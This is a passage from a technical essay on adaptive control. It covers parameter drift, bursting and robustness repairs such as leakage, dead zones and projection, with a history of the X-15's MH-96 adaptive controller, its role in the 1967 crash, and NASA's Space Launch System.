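Sensor noise can also enter the gains through the adaptation law. In Åström's simplest model of this, the randomly changing gain gives the error fat tails, so extreme values are much more common than a bell curve would predict. If the noise in the gain is strong enough, the error has infinite variance. An engineer who judged the safety margin from the typical error size would underestimate the chance of a very large error.

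### Persistent excitation

Anderson's example fails because a constant input contains too little information. Persistent excitation is the condition that rules this out. Let w(t) be the list of signals that the unknown parameters multiply, here u and −y. The input is persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a positive number δ such that, for every starting time t and every direction v of length 1,

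the integral of (v · w)² from t to t + T is at least δ.

Every combination of parameters must noticeably affect the data within every window. With a constant input and b = c, u and y settle at the same value. Raising the estimates of b and c by the same amount then doesn't change the predicted output, so the integral is zero in that direction and the estimates can drift along it.

For linear plants, the condition depends on how many frequencies the input contains. A constant input gives one piece of information, the size of the steady response, while a sinusoid gives two, the size of the response and its delay. Identifying n parameters therefore takes at least n/2 different frequencies, with a constant counting as half of one. One sinusoid is enough for b and c. At 1 radian per second, a plant with b = c = 1 passes 71 per cent of the signal with a lag of 45 degrees, while one with b = c =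 0.5 passes 45 per cent with a lag of 63 degrees. The sinusoid thus easily distinguishes two plants that have the same steady response to a constant input.

The variation also has to be strong compared with the disturbances. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, simulated a plant whose output accumulates its input. The right controller was u = r − y, where r is the command and y is the plant's output. For 85 time units, the command was varied but small, and a disturbance of −5y, capped at 0.5, acted on the plant's input. This disturbance happened to stabilise the plant, so the adaptation law moved the controller's feedback gain from −1 towards +4, which added to the disturbance's −5 gives the desired −1. Then the disturbance stopped and the command rose to 1. The controller's feedback now pushed the output away from its target, and the output burst. When Tsakalis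 repeated the two phases, the bursts recurred.

A smaller disturbance would not have made the bursts much smaller. Tsakalis shows that the same behaviour returns if the command is also reduced and the drift phase lasts longer. He also proves, for a wide class of estimators, that disturbances of any size can cause bursts in the estimation error. In the worst case, the size of a burst depends on the parameters' allowed range and the strength of the signals. These results describe what can happen under the most unfavourable inputs and don't show how often bursts occur in ordinary operation.

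Tsakalis describes a related problem in plants that change over time. While the input is uninformative, the plant's real parameters can move without producing any error, so the estimator cannot detect the change. The mismatch shows up only when the input changes, possibly just as the operator asks for a large manoeuvre.

When a system has unmodelled dynamics, the input must also contain suitable frequencies. The command at 16.1 radians per second in Rohrs's example was varied enough to identify two gains, yet it destabilised the loop. *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation* (Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly, 1985) gives a test for whether the signals' frequencies are suitable. The test multiplies the signal's energy at each frequency ω by the real part of H(jω), where H describes how the loop responds at that frequency, and adds up the results. The real part is positive when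 the response lags by less than a quarter of a cycle, and negative when the lag is between a quarter and three quarters. If the total is positive in every parameter direction, sufficiently slow adaptation is stable. If the energy is mostly at frequencies where the real part is negative, the parameters can drift away from their correct values.

The older stability proofs needed the real part of H to be positive at every frequency, but the lags in a real plant prevent this. In Rohrs's loop, at the starting gains, the real part is positive only when 31ω² is less than 527, which means below about 4.1 radians per second. The test applies only near the solution for which an engineer calculates H, and the run with a command at 8 radians per second did not become unstable, even though it was above that limit. The test still explains why a controller needs variation at low frequencies and why more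 variation at high frequencies can do harm.

A controller that holds an aircraft level or a tank at a constant temperature does its job best when its signals hardly change, but such signals provide little information about the plant. To keep the controller learning, the operator has to supply persistent excitation, which disturbs the quantity that the controller is supposed to keep steady.

### The dispute over Rohrs's conclusion

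Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in a laboratory report with the same title as the later paper, concluded that existing adaptive algorithms could not be used with confidence in practical designs because they could become unstable "with high probability". Practitioners already had reasons for caution, including the fatal 1967 crash of an X-15 rocket plane with an adaptive controller. But the report's conclusion applied to nearly every algorithm then in use, and it started what Xargay, Dobrokhodov and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, call an "ideological controversy".

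Rohrs and colleagues were more careful in the 1985 journal version. They limited their conclusion to the algorithms as published in the papers they cited, and called for research into how working adaptive systems differed from those algorithms. They wrote that until somebody solved the problem, engineers should consider the algorithms only where they could guarantee stable control, possibly by switching to a known stable backup controller.

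The journal printed a commentary by Åström alongside the paper. He accepted the simulations but thought the infinite-gain argument was incomplete. A constant command can determine only one parameter, and Rohrs's controller was adjusting two. The gains could therefore settle anywhere on a curve, and disturbances moved them along it until the loop failed. A large enough sinusoidal command at a low enough frequency would determine both gains and prevent the drift. Åström supported this with the analysis in his *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984).

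Åström suggested that if the engineers cannot choose the command, the controller should monitor the excitation and, when there is too little, either add a test signal or switch off adaptation. He summed this up as the rule "don't fit a model to bad data". Several practical systems already followed some version of this rule, which would help explain why they had not failed as Rohrs's simulations did.

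Anderson describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. He includes it among several failures of adaptive control, and says confidence in the technology depends on explaining such failures and finding remedies for them. The counterexample shows that a set of algorithms fails under certain inputs, which does not prove that every adaptive controller must fail, or that a given one will fail under the inputs it meets in use.

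Rohrs and colleagues could partly answer this, because designers can restrict a controller's commands but not its disturbances. With constant commands, every system they analysed drifted under a sinusoidal disturbance, whatever frequency they tried. They agreed that excitation could help, but warned that it may protect against only extremely small disturbances or modelling errors. This seems right for the unmodified algorithms, because holding a constant value against a persistent disturbance is one of the most common tasks in control. Åström was right that the fault lay in adapting on uninformative data, which engineers can detect and avoid. The two sides soon wrote a joint report, *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (Rohrs, Stein and Åström, 1985). Others developed repairs such as leakage, projection and dead zones.

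Twenty-five years later, Xargay and colleagues reproduced the problem with the autopilot of a small unmanned aircraft. They put a conventional adaptive controller around the autopilot to improve turn-rate control, and added unmodelled dynamics in software. In tests that connected the real flight hardware to a simulated aircraft, the controller accurately tracked commands that varied slowly, at 0.1 and 0.5 radians per second. At 1 radian per second, it burst for about 20 seconds, commanding turn rates of up to 100 degrees per second in both directions.

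The autopilot had fixed limits on the commands it would pass on, which the adaptive controller could not change. Xargay and colleagues believe that without those limits the aircraft would probably have been lost in a real flight. The added dynamics were deliberately harsher than Rohrs's, and the work was meant to demonstrate a newer type of controller. The test therefore shows that bursting can happen on flight hardware but gives little evidence of how often it would.

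### When adaptation is as fast as the plant

The MIT rule can fail even without disturbances or unmodelled dynamics. Anderson lists its "unpredictable failure" among the flaws of adaptive control that were not obvious at first. An example with one adjustable parameter shows why the failure is unpredictable.

Suppose the plant behaves like two one-second lags in a row, and the controller multiplies the command by θ before passing it on. The plant's overall gain is really 1, but the engineers don't know that. The reference model has the same two lags and a gain of 1, so the correct θ is 1. The MIT rule is then

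θ′ = −γ × e × (output of the reference model).

After a constant command r, the model's output settles at r. From then on, any remaining error in θ changes according to the poles of

s³ + 2s² + s + γr² = 0.

The test used for Rohrs's cubic shows that this is stable only if γr² is less than 2. The adaptation law is itself a feedback loop, with a gain margin of 2/(γr²). With γ = 0.5, the margin is 4 for a command of 1 and falls to 1 for a command of 2. A command of 3 makes the system unstable. The margin shrinks as the command grows, even if nobody changes a setting, so engineers could test the controller thoroughly with small commands and find nothing wrong.

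The corrections arrive late, as in an ordinary loop with too much gain. A change in θ takes a few seconds to show up fully in the output, and if the rule keeps changing θ during that time, θ overshoots. When γr² is 0.1, θ takes about ten seconds to get most of the way to its correct value, which is slow enough for the output to keep up. Near the limit of 2, θ and the output change at similar speeds.

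The safe arrangement is for the parameters to change much more slowly than the signals in the loop, which engineers call time-scale separation. They can then treat the gains as almost constant when they analyse the plant's fast response, and average over that response when they analyse the gains. Kokotovic and colleagues rely on this separation for their stability test. *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* lists "fast adaptation" as one of five kinds of instability, alongside parameter drift. In common reference-model designs, faster adaptation also reduces the delay the loop can tolerate, which approaches zero as the speed of adaptation increases without limit.

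But slow adaptation does not prevent drift. Kokotovic and colleagues note that parameters can drift even when adaptation is infinitesimally slow and the signals are persistently exciting, if too much of the signals' energy is at the wrong frequencies. In the scalar example at the start of this section, adapting ten times more slowly delays instability from 2.9 hours to about 29. A ten-hour test of the slower controller would end with the gain at 22, the gain margin down to 1.4, and the error smaller than at any earlier point in the test.

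## Which repairs made adaptive control robust, and what do they cost?

Engineers made adaptive control robust by pulling the gains back, pausing adaptation when the data are poor, confining the gains to a fixed range, or checking each change before keeping it. Every repair has a drawback, usually less accurate tracking or slower learning. Each also requires information that the controller can't get from its tracking error, such as the size of the largest disturbance or a range of safe gains. If that information is wrong, the loop can still become unstable.

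The repairs are easy to compare on the scalar loop from the previous section, which has plant x′ = ax + u + d, controller u = −kx and adaptation law k′ = γx². Annaswamy and Fradkov describe many of the repairs as subtracting a correction term from a law like this one. They compare this with regularisation in machine learning, which adds a penalty for large parameters to the score that training minimises.

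### Leakage

Leakage, or sigma-modification, which Ioannou and Kokotovic proposed in the early 1980s, makes the gain decay:

k′ = γx² − σk.

Here σ is a small positive number. With σ = 0.01, a gain shrinks by 1 per cent every second unless an error drives it back up.

The proof uses the same function as before, V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ), where k* is any fixed gain greater than a. Its rate of change is now

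−(k* − a)x² + xd − (σ/γ) × k(k − k*).

The disturbance term xd grows in proportion to x, while the other two terms grow as the squares of x and k. V therefore falls whenever x or k is large enough, so neither can grow without limit.

In the earlier drift example, with a = 0 and with γ and d both 1, the gain passed its stability limit of 31.4 after 2.9 hours. With leakage, it stops rising where the two terms of the adaptation law balance, at

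k = (γd²/σ)^(1/3).

For σ = 0.01 this is 4.6, which leaves a gain margin of 6.8. The drawback is that the error stays at 0.22 instead of shrinking with time.

A bounded gain can still be too high. If the disturbance is 20 instead of 1, the formula gives a gain of 34, and the loop becomes unstable before the gain reaches that value. To choose σ, engineers need some idea of both the largest disturbance and the gain at which the real plant becomes unstable.

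Leakage also does harm when there is no disturbance, because it keeps pulling the gain toward zero even when the controller is working well. Suppose that a = 1, so x grows without bound unless the gain k exceeds 1. The original law raises k enough to bring x to zero. With leakage, k then falls, and the loop can settle only where k = a and x = √(σa/γ), which is 0.1 for γ = 1 and σ = 0.01. Near that point, x and k oscillate with a period of about 44 seconds, and the oscillations take more than three minutes to shrink by two-thirds.

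Further from it, the swings are bursts. If x starts at 1 and the gain at 0, the gain rises to about 2.4 within a few seconds and x shrinks towards zero. The gain then decays, and after about a minute and a half it drops below 1, which makes the loop unstable. At first x is so small that its growth isn't noticeable, but about three and a half minutes after the start it bursts to about 0.7 and drives the gain back up. The cycle then repeats with smaller bursts. Noise would keep x from becoming so small, so real bursts would probably come sooner and be milder.

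*Bursting phenomena in continuous-time adaptive systems with a σ-modification* (Hsu and Costa, 1987) showed that leakage, a repair for drift, can by itself cause a different failure, bursting.

One remedy is to pull the gain towards a chosen value k₀ instead of zero. If k₀ is greater than a, the loop can rest at x = 0 and the bursts stop. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2011) mentions another remedy, which is to apply the pull only when the parameters exceed a known bound. Both remedies require engineers to know in advance roughly which gains work.

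### Leakage that fades with the error

In 1987 Narendra and Annaswamy proposed e-modification, which scales the pull by the size of the error:

k′ = γx² − σ|x|k.

As x approaches zero, both terms vanish and the gain stops changing. In the example that burst under ordinary leakage, the gain again rises to about 2.4, but it then stays there and x goes to zero. Perfect tracking is still not certain, because when a = 1 the loop has another resting point at x = σa/γ, or 0.01 with the same settings, and it can settle there if it starts nearby.

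The proof resembles the one for leakage. When the gain k is large, the pull outweighs the disturbance, so k cannot drift to infinity. In the drift example, k stops at √(γd/σ), which is 10 for σ = 0.01. The error is then 0.1 and the gain margin is 3.1. Here too, choosing σ requires a bound on the disturbance.

The fading pull also has a disadvantage once the disturbance ends. Ordinary leakage then brings the gain back down, but with e-modification the error and the pull vanish almost at once, and the gain stays close to 10. An hour-long disturbance could leave the plant running for years with a gain margin of 3.1.

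### Dead zones

A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is small enough for the disturbance to explain it:

k′ = γx² if |x| is greater than η, and 0 otherwise.

The original proof failed only for small errors, where the disturbance could make V grow. A dead zone keeps the gain constant when the error is that small. In the drift example, the gain k rises until the error d/k falls to η, then stops at d/η. With η = 0.2 and a disturbance d = 1, the gain stops at 5.

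To choose η, engineers must know how large the disturbance can get. In Sanei and French's version, the controller has a fixed gain as well as an adapted one, and η is the largest expected disturbance divided by the fixed gain. If the real disturbance is larger than expected, drift resumes. In the drift example with η = 0.2, a disturbance of 20 would push the gain towards 100.

The controller also loses accuracy. The proof guarantees only that the error ends up inside the dead zone, even if the disturbance later disappears. Tsakalis measured this loss in the simulation described earlier, where a small, varied command with a disturbance alternated with a larger, constant command without one. A dead zone set slightly above the largest disturbance made the bursts much smaller. But during the undisturbed periods the tracking error reached nearly 2, for a command of 1, because the controller ignored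 errors it could have learned from.

Tsakalis also proved that a dead zone cannot rule out large bursts if the plant changes, however slowly, while its signals are uninformative.

### Projection

Projection stops the gain at a limit:

k′ = γx² if k is less than k_max, and 0 otherwise.

The gain stays bounded whatever the error, so engineers can guarantee the bound without proving anything about the plant. But they must know a range that includes a gain high enough to control the plant and none that would destabilise it. If they set k_max to 10 and a turns out to be 12, no permitted gain can stabilise the plant, and x grows without limit.

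The table applies each repair to the drift example, with the same hidden delay. The settings are arbitrary, so the table doesn't show which repair is most accurate.

| Repair | Final gain | Lasting error | Gain margin | If the disturbance is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | shrinks until the loop fails | none after 2.9 hours | unstable after 26 seconds |
| Leakage, σ = 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.22 | 6.8 | unstable |
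| e-modification, σ = 0.01 | 10 | 0.10 | 3.1 | unstable |
| Dead zone, η = 0.2 | 5 | 0.20 | 6.3 | unstable |
| Projection, k_max = 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 3.1 | stable, with an error of 2 |

Only projection still works under the larger disturbance, because its limit does not depend on the disturbance. But it does not stop the gain from drifting up to that limit. Under a constant disturbance, the gain rises to k_max and stays there, leaving the loop with the smallest gain margin the engineers allowed.

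Sanei and French compared projection against a dead zone by adding up the largest error, the largest control action and the fastest change in control action. They proved that if engineers know a bound on the disturbance, the dead zone has the lower worst-case total whenever the projection limit is far enough out. As the limit moves outwards, the ratio of projection's total to the dead zone's grows without bound. The controller is identical to the unrepaired one until the gain reaches the limit, so a limit set very far out as a precaution gives almost no protection. Their *Projections or Dead-Zones* extends the comparison to a broader class of linear plants and also reports conditions under which projection does better.

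A controller can try to learn the range from data. Tsakalis tested a method that rules out combinations of parameter values that are inconsistent with the measurements so far, given an assumed bound on the noise, and restricts the controller to those that remain. In the simulation, the controller burst early on, much like one with fixed limits. Later bursts were much smaller, and the error went to zero whenever the disturbance was absent.

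But much of the information had come from the early burst. When Tsakalis started with the undisturbed period instead, there was no large burst, the set stayed much bigger, and small errors persisted. So this controller learned the safe range partly from data it gathered outside that range. The method also requires a correct noise bound. With a wrong one, the data may rule out every possible value, and the estimator then has to start again. The method protects against bursts only if the plant doesn't change.

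### Why a safe limit on the gain isn't a proof

A loop can be stable at every fixed gain in a range but unstable when the gain varies within that range. Keeping a varying gain below the value at which a fixed gain would make the loop unstable may therefore not be enough.

Suppose the loop behaves like a weight on a spring with a little friction,

x″ + 0.1x′ + kx = 0,

where x″ is the acceleration and the gain k acts as the stiffness of the spring. The weight comes to rest for any fixed positive k. Now suppose the gain is 4 whenever the weight is moving towards the centre and 1 whenever it is moving away. The stiff spring accelerates the weight strongly, and the soft spring then lets it travel about 1.8 times as far out as it started. After ten half-swings, the movement is more than 300 times as large. An adaptation law can produce this kind of timing because it calculates the changes in the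 gain from the same signals that are swinging. One of Rohrs's runs became unstable while its gains were still well inside the range that was safe for a fixed controller.

A proof for projection therefore has to cover moving gains. Matsutani and colleagues gave one for linear plants with unmodelled dynamics. Projection bounds the parameters whatever the error does, so they could treat the loop as a linear system whose coefficients vary within known bounds. They showed that the signals stay bounded from any starting state. According to the paper, leakage and e-modification could not have given this result. The proofs for those methods assume a disturbance with a fixed maximum size, but unmodelled dynamics respond to the controller, so their effect can grow with the error.

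The theorem assumes that the controller can measure every state of the plant, not just its output, and that the engineers know a bound on the parameters. The hidden dynamics must also satisfy

4 × β_m × β_η × θ_max × λ_max < 1.

Here β_η is larger when the control signal drives the hidden dynamics more strongly or when they decay more slowly, and β_m is a similar quantity for the reference model. θ_max is the limit on the feedback gains, and λ_max is the maximum strength of the plant's response to the controller. Doubling the permitted range of gains therefore halves the hidden dynamics the theorem can tolerate. Matsutani and colleagues extend the theorem to time delays but acknowledge that the condition then essentially requires the plant to be stable without a controller. This excludes unstable plants, for which losing control would be most dangerous.

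In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) applied projection to Rohrs's plant. They limited the feedback gain to 16.7, just below the value of about 17 at which the fixed loop becomes unstable. Unlike Rohrs, they adapted only the feedback gain and fixed the gain on the command at its correct value. Setting that value requires knowing how strongly the plant responds to its input.

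Their proof shows that if the error becomes large, the adaptation law pushes the gain into a thin layer next to the limit before the error can grow much further. Inside the layer, the gain varies so little that the loop behaves almost like one with a fixed gain of 16.7, which is stable, so the error stays within a known bound. The gain can leave the layer only when the error is no larger than the reference model's largest output. For Rohrs's plant, the proof works only if the layer is less than about 0.00000005 thick. The bound on the error grows as the layer gets thinner, so here it is far too large to be a useful performance guarantee.

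In simulation, the limit did prevent instability. With one of Rohrs's destabilising commands, the gain rose for about 23 minutes, reached the region near the limit and stayed there, while the signals remained bounded. Without the limit, they became unstable. Two other runs show how little a bounded signal can mean:

- A constant command of 10 produced an oscillation that never died out, with the gain leaving and re-entering the region near the limit about every eight seconds.
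- A one-second pulse drove the gain into the same region, between 15 and 16.7. The gain left the region as the pulse ended, but re-entered it 0.3 seconds later and stayed there, with a gain margin of less than 1.14.

### Better data, or no adaptation

Åström's remedy for drift, a test signal or a pause in adaptation whenever excitation is too low, leaves the adaptation law itself unchanged.

Annaswamy and Fradkov report that the unmodified law keeps every signal bounded if the level of persistent excitation exceeds a constant times the largest disturbance. In the scalar case, this threshold equals the steady error that the disturbance would cause in a loop behaving exactly like the reference model. If draughts would shift a furnace by 2 degrees, a test signal that meets the condition has to move it by more than 2 degrees on average, so the repair disturbs the furnace more than the draughts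 do.

Controlling an uncertain plant well takes some probing, to learn about the plant, and some caution, to keep it stable. Too much of either interferes with the other. Feldbaum described this conflict in 1960 as the problem of dual control.

Pausing adaptation avoids the disturbance, but the controller then can't follow a plant that changes during the pause. The monitor that decides when to pause also needs an excitation threshold, which depends on the noise.

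Miller (2017), in *Classical Pole Placement Adaptive Control Revisited*, uses a test for bad data in a discrete-time controller. The engineers start with a bounded set of parameter values that contains the true ones. If the error at a step is larger than any plant in the set could produce from the current signals, the disturbance must account for much of it, and the controller can skip that update. With projection onto the set, the effect of the starting state dies away exponentially and the effect of noise is at most a fixed multiple of the noise, even without probing.

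The set must be convex, meaning that any point between two members is also a member, and the controller must be able to control every plant in it. Engineers who don't know the sign of the plant's response cannot meet both conditions. A convex set that includes responses of 1 and −1 also includes 0, for which the controller has no effect.

Miller also found that a common numerical safeguard weakens the controller. The original estimator divides by the size of the signals, so engineers usually add a constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by almost zero. The estimator then learns very slowly from small signals. In Miller's example, the starting estimates are wrong enough to make any deviation grow by 50% at each step. A deviation of one millionth grows almost uncorrected for 17 steps and reaches nearly a thousand times its original size. The smaller the initial deviation, the more it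 multiplies, so no fixed multiple of the initial deviation can bound its growth.

### Small, checked changes

A controller can also go wrong by relying on a model outside the conditions in which it is accurate. In his 2005 review, Anderson describes a model that fits a plant well under a controller with a gain of 1 but badly under one with a gain of 100.

Suppose, for example, that the model is a single one-second lag, but the real plant also has two hidden lags of 0.05 seconds each. At a gain of 1, the model and the plant settle at the same value and at similar speeds, so the data appear to confirm the model. At a gain of 100, the model predicts a fast, smooth response with an error of 1 per cent, but the real loop is unstable above a gain of about 44. Collecting more data at a gain of 1 would do little to reveal this, because the hidden lags barely affect the response there.

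Anderson and colleagues developed a method called windsurfing, named after the way beginners learn the sport, starting with slow manoeuvres and gradually trying faster ones. Engineers begin with a cautious controller they know is stable. They fit a model to data from the running loop, use it to design a slightly faster controller, and compare the real response with the model's prediction. If the two agree, the engineers take another small step. Otherwise they fit a new model first, and they stop when no model supports a faster controller.

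In the example, the mismatch appears well before the loop fails. At a gain of 10, the model still predicts a smooth response, but the real output overshoots its final value by about a quarter. The gain margin is still 4.4, so engineers who check at that point can stop before the loop fails.

This approach depends on a safe starting controller and on steps small enough for the warning to come before the failure. It is also slow, because each step needs enough data to tell a real mismatch from noise. The test has to cover the behaviour that the faster controller will affect. If the engineers compared only where the output settles, the model and the plant would agree at every stable gain, so the test would give no warning before instability.

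### A separate test for stability

Rosa, Shamma and colleagues (2009), in *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, use two algorithms. One selects controllers for performance and can be almost any adaptation law. The other, the Stability Overlay, determines whether the selected controller may stay in use.

The overlay picks controllers from a finite list and runs each for a trial period. It measures how large the plant's inputs and outputs have been, giving older values less weight. A controller passes if this measure at the end of the trial is no higher than a fixed fraction of its starting value, plus an allowance for disturbances. If a controller fails, the overlay removes it from the list. If all of them fail, it restores the list and increases both the trial period and the allowance.

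Rosa and colleagues proved that the signals stay bounded if at least one controller on the list stabilises the plant. The proof assumes bounded disturbances and a linear, unchanging plant whose internal state can be worked out from its output. It doesn't require knowing the disturbance bound or having a model of the plant. Eventually the trial period and the allowance become large enough for a stabilising controller to pass every time. From then on the list cannot run out, so each bad controller can fail only a limited number of times. The result holds however the performance algorithm chooses.

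Rosa and colleagues tested the overlay on Rohrs's plant, with the disturbance that had made the gains drift. They let both adapted gains range from −50 to 50 in bins of width 2, which gives about 2,500 combinations. Many of these were unstable, but after two disqualifications the overlay reached a pair of gains that kept the loop stable for the rest of the 2,000-second simulation. They note that simple limits on the gains could have done the same if chosen well. Limits that are too wide allow instability, and limits that are too narrow hurt performance.

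The main drawback is that the overlay detects a bad controller by running it. A short trial may disqualify good controllers before they have had time to work, while a long one keeps a bad controller running. In the earlier bursting example, the loop had a pole at +20 after the estimates changed sign. A one-second trial of that controller would multiply any deviation by nearly 500 million. The signals would be finite, so the theorem would still hold, but no real machine would survive. Rosa and colleagues warn that such a system may lack "practical stability".

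The overlay also tests only for stability, so it can accept a gain with almost no safety margin. On Rohrs's plant, a feedback gain of 16.9 could pass if the trial were long enough, even though raising it by 1 per cent would make the loop unstable. A designer who wants to preserve a gain margin of 2 needs either a test that measures the margin or a list that excludes the high gains from the start.

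### Information from outside the adaptation law

The repairs work by adding information that the adaptation law did not learn. The designer sets a dead zone using a judgement about the largest disturbance, and a projection limit using a judgement about the plant. The Stability Overlay works only if someone has put at least one good controller on its list. Even the unrepaired controllers relied on some prior knowledge. For one common type, the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) assumes that the designer knows the plant's delay, an upper limit on its complexity and the sign of its response.

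Researchers have removed some of these requirements. Nussbaum showed in 1983 how a controller could work even when the sign of the plant's response is unknown. But Annaswamy and Fradkov note that relaxing such assumptions can create other problems, including poor robustness caused by high gains.

The added information protects the margin only while the optimizer cannot change that information. In the drift example with leakage, cutting σ from 0.01 to 0.0001 would reduce the lasting error from 0.22 to 0.05, but it would also reduce the gain margin from 6.8 to 1.5. A process that tuned σ to improve tracking would make that change. Narrowing the dead zone or raising the projection limit would also reduce both the error and the margin.

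## What have engineers and regulators let machines adjust in practice?

Engineers and regulators have let machines adjust their own gains and retrain themselves, but usually within limits that people set in advance. In the 1960s, the X-15 rocket plane had a controller that raised its gains to the edge of instability. Although the gains had an upper limit, the controller contributed to a fatal crash. NASA's Space Launch System rocket uses a related design that adjusts gains over a narrower range and is built on a conventional controller. European machinery law restricts which settings a learning machine may change. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a list of changes to a medical device before they are made.

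### A controller that worked at the edge of stability

After a B-52 released it at about 45,000 feet, the X-15 could climb above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air for the control surfaces to push against. A few minutes later it fell back into denser air, where the same movement of a surface had a much larger effect. On two of the three aircraft, the pilot selected the gains. The third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96.

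NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the aircraft's adaptive controller worked. A reference model calculated how fast the aircraft should rotate when the pilot moved the stick, with a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The controller multiplied the difference between that rate and the actual rate by a gain, and used the result to move the control surfaces. A gain changer monitored the control loop for a small oscillation at the frequency where instability would first appear. If the oscillation was smaller than a preset size, the gain rose, and if it was larger, the gain fell. This was meant to keep the gain close to the value at which the loop just begins to oscillate on its own.

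At the critical gain, the gain margin is 1. The MIT rule did not account for the margin, but the MH-96 measured it and used the measurement to keep the margin as small as possible. Its designers wanted the aircraft to follow the reference model closely in all conditions, which requires a high gain. The method also worked without accurate advance knowledge of the aerodynamics.

The X-15-3's adaptive control system worked well on most flights. NASA considered the aircraft better than the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere, because it damped oscillations earlier during re-entry. Across 65 flights, pilots generally didn't notice when electronic components failed, partly because the changing gain compensated. That made the aircraft easier to fly, but it also removed a warning that something had failed.

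The MH-96's main weakness was the way it measured its margin. NASA found that the gain was away from its critical value most of the time. Because of slack in the control linkages, a small oscillation could not get all the way round the loop, so the gain changer detected nothing and the gain kept rising. During re-entry, the critical gain fell quickly as the air became denser, but the actual gain often stayed at its maximum. At other times, turbulence, electrical noise or the pilot's stick movements had the same effect on the gain changer as an oscillation, and the gain dropped too low.

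Large commands could cause a more dangerous error by saturating the electronics. The gain changer then could not detect the small oscillation, so the gain rose past its critical value and the loop became unstable. The oscillation grew until the control surfaces were moving as fast as they could, and then sustained itself. Because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, saturation in one could leave no control over the other. On two flights, the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll.

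Engineers had set a maximum gain, but a maximum suited to thin air was far too high in dense air. Projection has the same weakness if its limit stays fixed while the range of safe gains changes during operation.

### The crash of 15 November 1967

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timed account of the X-15-3's last flight. Major Michael Adams separated from the B-52 at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, electricity began arcing in the motor of an experiment on the right wingtip, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Managers had not required the equipment to be tested in high-altitude conditions because they didn't consider it critical to flight.

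The data reaching the ground became erratic, and cockpit warning lights indicated faults in the flight-data computer and the instruments. Adams switched his main attitude instrument to a mode pilots used only occasionally. At 10:31:40 he began rocking the wings for an experiment. He banked further than planned, and the nose started drifting slowly to the right. At 10:32:28 he reported losing the dampers that steadied the aircraft in pitch and roll. Ground control kept telling him he was looking "real good".

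At 10:33:05, just after the top of the climb, Adams took direct control of the small rockets that turned the aircraft in thin air. He did not correct the heading error. Barshi and colleagues think he was probably reading the instrument as if it were in its normal mode. He also left the MH-96 on, although the procedure was to disengage it. At 10:34:01 he reported a spin.

After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin, upside down and diving at 45 degrees. Seven seconds later, at 10:34:37, the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel at 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started breaking up 17 seconds later, and Adams died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one up to then to have killed the crew of an aerospace vehicle with adaptive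 flight control in flight.

### How much of the blame belongs to adaptation?

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky tried to reproduce the crash in simulation. They modelled the aircraft's dynamics and the MH-96 from published descriptions and replaced the pilot with an automatic controller. Eighty seconds into the flight, they cut the right-hand control surface's effectiveness by 80 per cent to represent the electrical disturbance.

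The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin, and its adaptive gain oscillated. However, its wing-rocking manoeuvre was not excessive, and it never recovered from the spin. The simulation shows that a large loss of control on one side could have produced most of the known events, but it doesn't show that such a loss occurred. Dydek and colleagues had no recorded flight data from the crash and took the sequence of events from radio transcripts.

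NASA's later investigation used reconstructed flight data. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) attribute the loss of control to electrical power, flight control and instrument failures, which also affected the pilot's decisions. Barshi and colleagues add that ground control had clear signs of trouble and that ending the mission then would very likely have saved the aircraft.

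In this account, adaptation did not start the accident but made it worse in two ways. The MH-96 switched on the small rockets automatically when its gain was high, as it normally was in thin air. Electrical noise could lower the gain and so interrupt the rockets, which Barshi and colleagues describe as working only intermittently while Adams was rocking the wings. After the spin, the controller's oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. Barshi and colleagues conclude that turning off the MH-96 would probably have prevented that oscillation. Adaptation therefore played a large part in the break-up and a smaller part in the spin.

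Dydek and colleagues go further and claim that with a modern adaptive controller every X-15 flight would have been safe. Their design does fix one of the MH-96's known faults. It calculates how much of the tracking error comes from control surfaces reaching their limits and adapts only to the rest:

error used for adaptation = total error − error caused by the limits.

This prevents the controller from changing its parameters in response to an error that no parameter could remove. In the simulation, the new controller recovered from the fault and completed the manoeuvre. But the fault was a loss of control effectiveness, which the design explicitly allows for, and the test did not include a confusing instrument or a pilot misreading it. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) presents the work more cautiously, as a study of "how and what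 if" scenarios.

Simulation can also miss a failure that nobody thinks to simulate. In NASA's article *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, Orr says that designers relying only on simulation might not have found the MH-96's final oscillation. His team also used describing functions, an older technique that replaces a nonlinear part of a loop, such as a speed limit on a control surface, with its approximate effect on a sine wave. Engineers can then calculate the size and frequency at which an oscillation would sustain itself.

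### The Space Launch System

NASA returned to the MH-96's oscillation detector when it designed the Space Launch System, the rocket for its Artemis Moon missions. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control on NASA's Space Launch* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) explains why a rocket might need to adapt. Engineers cannot check their model of a large rocket with a few gentle test flights. In 1995 a Conestoga rocket lost control because the engineers' model had the wrong frequency for a bending vibration. The controller kept reacting to the vibration until the steering system ran out of hydraulic fluid.

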